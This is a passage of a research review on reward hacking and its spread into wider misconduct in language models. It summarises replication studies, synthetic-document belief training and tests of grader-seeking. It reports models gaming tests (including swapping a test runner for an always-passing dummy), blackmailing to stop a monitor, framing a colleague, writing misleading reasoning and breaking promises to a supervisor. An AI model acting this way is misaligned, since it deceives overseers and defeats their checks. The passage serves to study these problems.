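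The usual explanation is that human-written text links cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding forbidden cheating would then make both the cheating and the other bad conduct more likely, while rewarding permitted cheating would mostly reinforce doing what the prompt allows. If that is right, what receives credit depends partly on what the model associates with the action.

The study shows that credit for one kind of action can spread to situations where that action isn't possible. It is poor evidence that the model wanted reward, because sabotage and hidden aims earned it no reward in these tests.

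### Mixed replications

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) reports a replication using openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat in most settings, even when their prompt described the tricks and told them not to use them. The wider misconduct was inconsistent, and much of it came from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another test, the model can use blackmail to stop the rollout of a system that would monitor it.

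| Model and how it learned about the tricks | Overall misconduct | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

These are some of the most misaligned runs. Permission to cheat didn't clearly help, and the worst results on the two tests in the table came from models trained with inoculation prompts. Replying to a reader, Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from these results.

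They also found that when training included a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, the model often described an honest attempt at the problem in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway. That reasoning would have misled anyone who used it to judge the model's motives.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks with different weaknesses. The models found the exploits without being told about them in advance. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. In some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

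Both models also cheated more in new environments, but Anthropic's tests for wider misconduct found almost none. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil was meant to make the misconduct worse, but it did not. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. A model with a strong drive for reward should have searched each new environment for weaknesses, but these models often tried one idea and stopped. In one maze, they could have found and exploited the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce a more general drive.

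*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) came closer to Anthropic's result. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so the model could pass only by cheating. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. With a prompt saying that cheating counted as aligned behavior in this case, misconduct stayed about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

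They then tried to give the model the same belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model praised reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores in separate runs were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. The model's stated views on cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect its other behavior.

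The documents did work when they introduced a new association. One model was trained on documents that described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. When it learned to cheat, it also began to judge ethical questions that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that making a new association is easier than breaking an old one, though they tested only one model and one training environment.

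Permission in the prompt may not entirely remove the wider misconduct, either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the misconduct so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test for reward-seeking directly, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the difference between the copies is

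Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

where logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model tends to side with the grader. Changing only the belief about the grader wouldn't be enough, because a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing.

They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law more often as training progressed. Its choices between any two of those three changed much less.

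In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on that belief.

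Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and it usually identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three of four tests, the model trained to please users scored as slightly favoring the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favor the grader. Changes between stages of training are therefore better evidence than any single score.

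The same method gives some evidence against the toolkit explanation. A version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reward-hack was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33. These preferences were about style, such as which quotation marks to use, so a collection of tricks for beating tests wouldn't easily explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

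These results show that a model's beliefs about the grader can affect what it does, but they don't show why it cares about the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to avoid being modified would both follow the grader in these tests. They might behave very differently once no grader could affect them.

The results also don't meet Turner's standard for a reward optimizer. When the o3 model broke its promise, it also completed the task and did not tamper with the reward signal. One transcript comes closer, in which a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one after detecting that the grader rewarded even numbers. But Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, and Turner's prediction is about what a model does reliably across many tasks.
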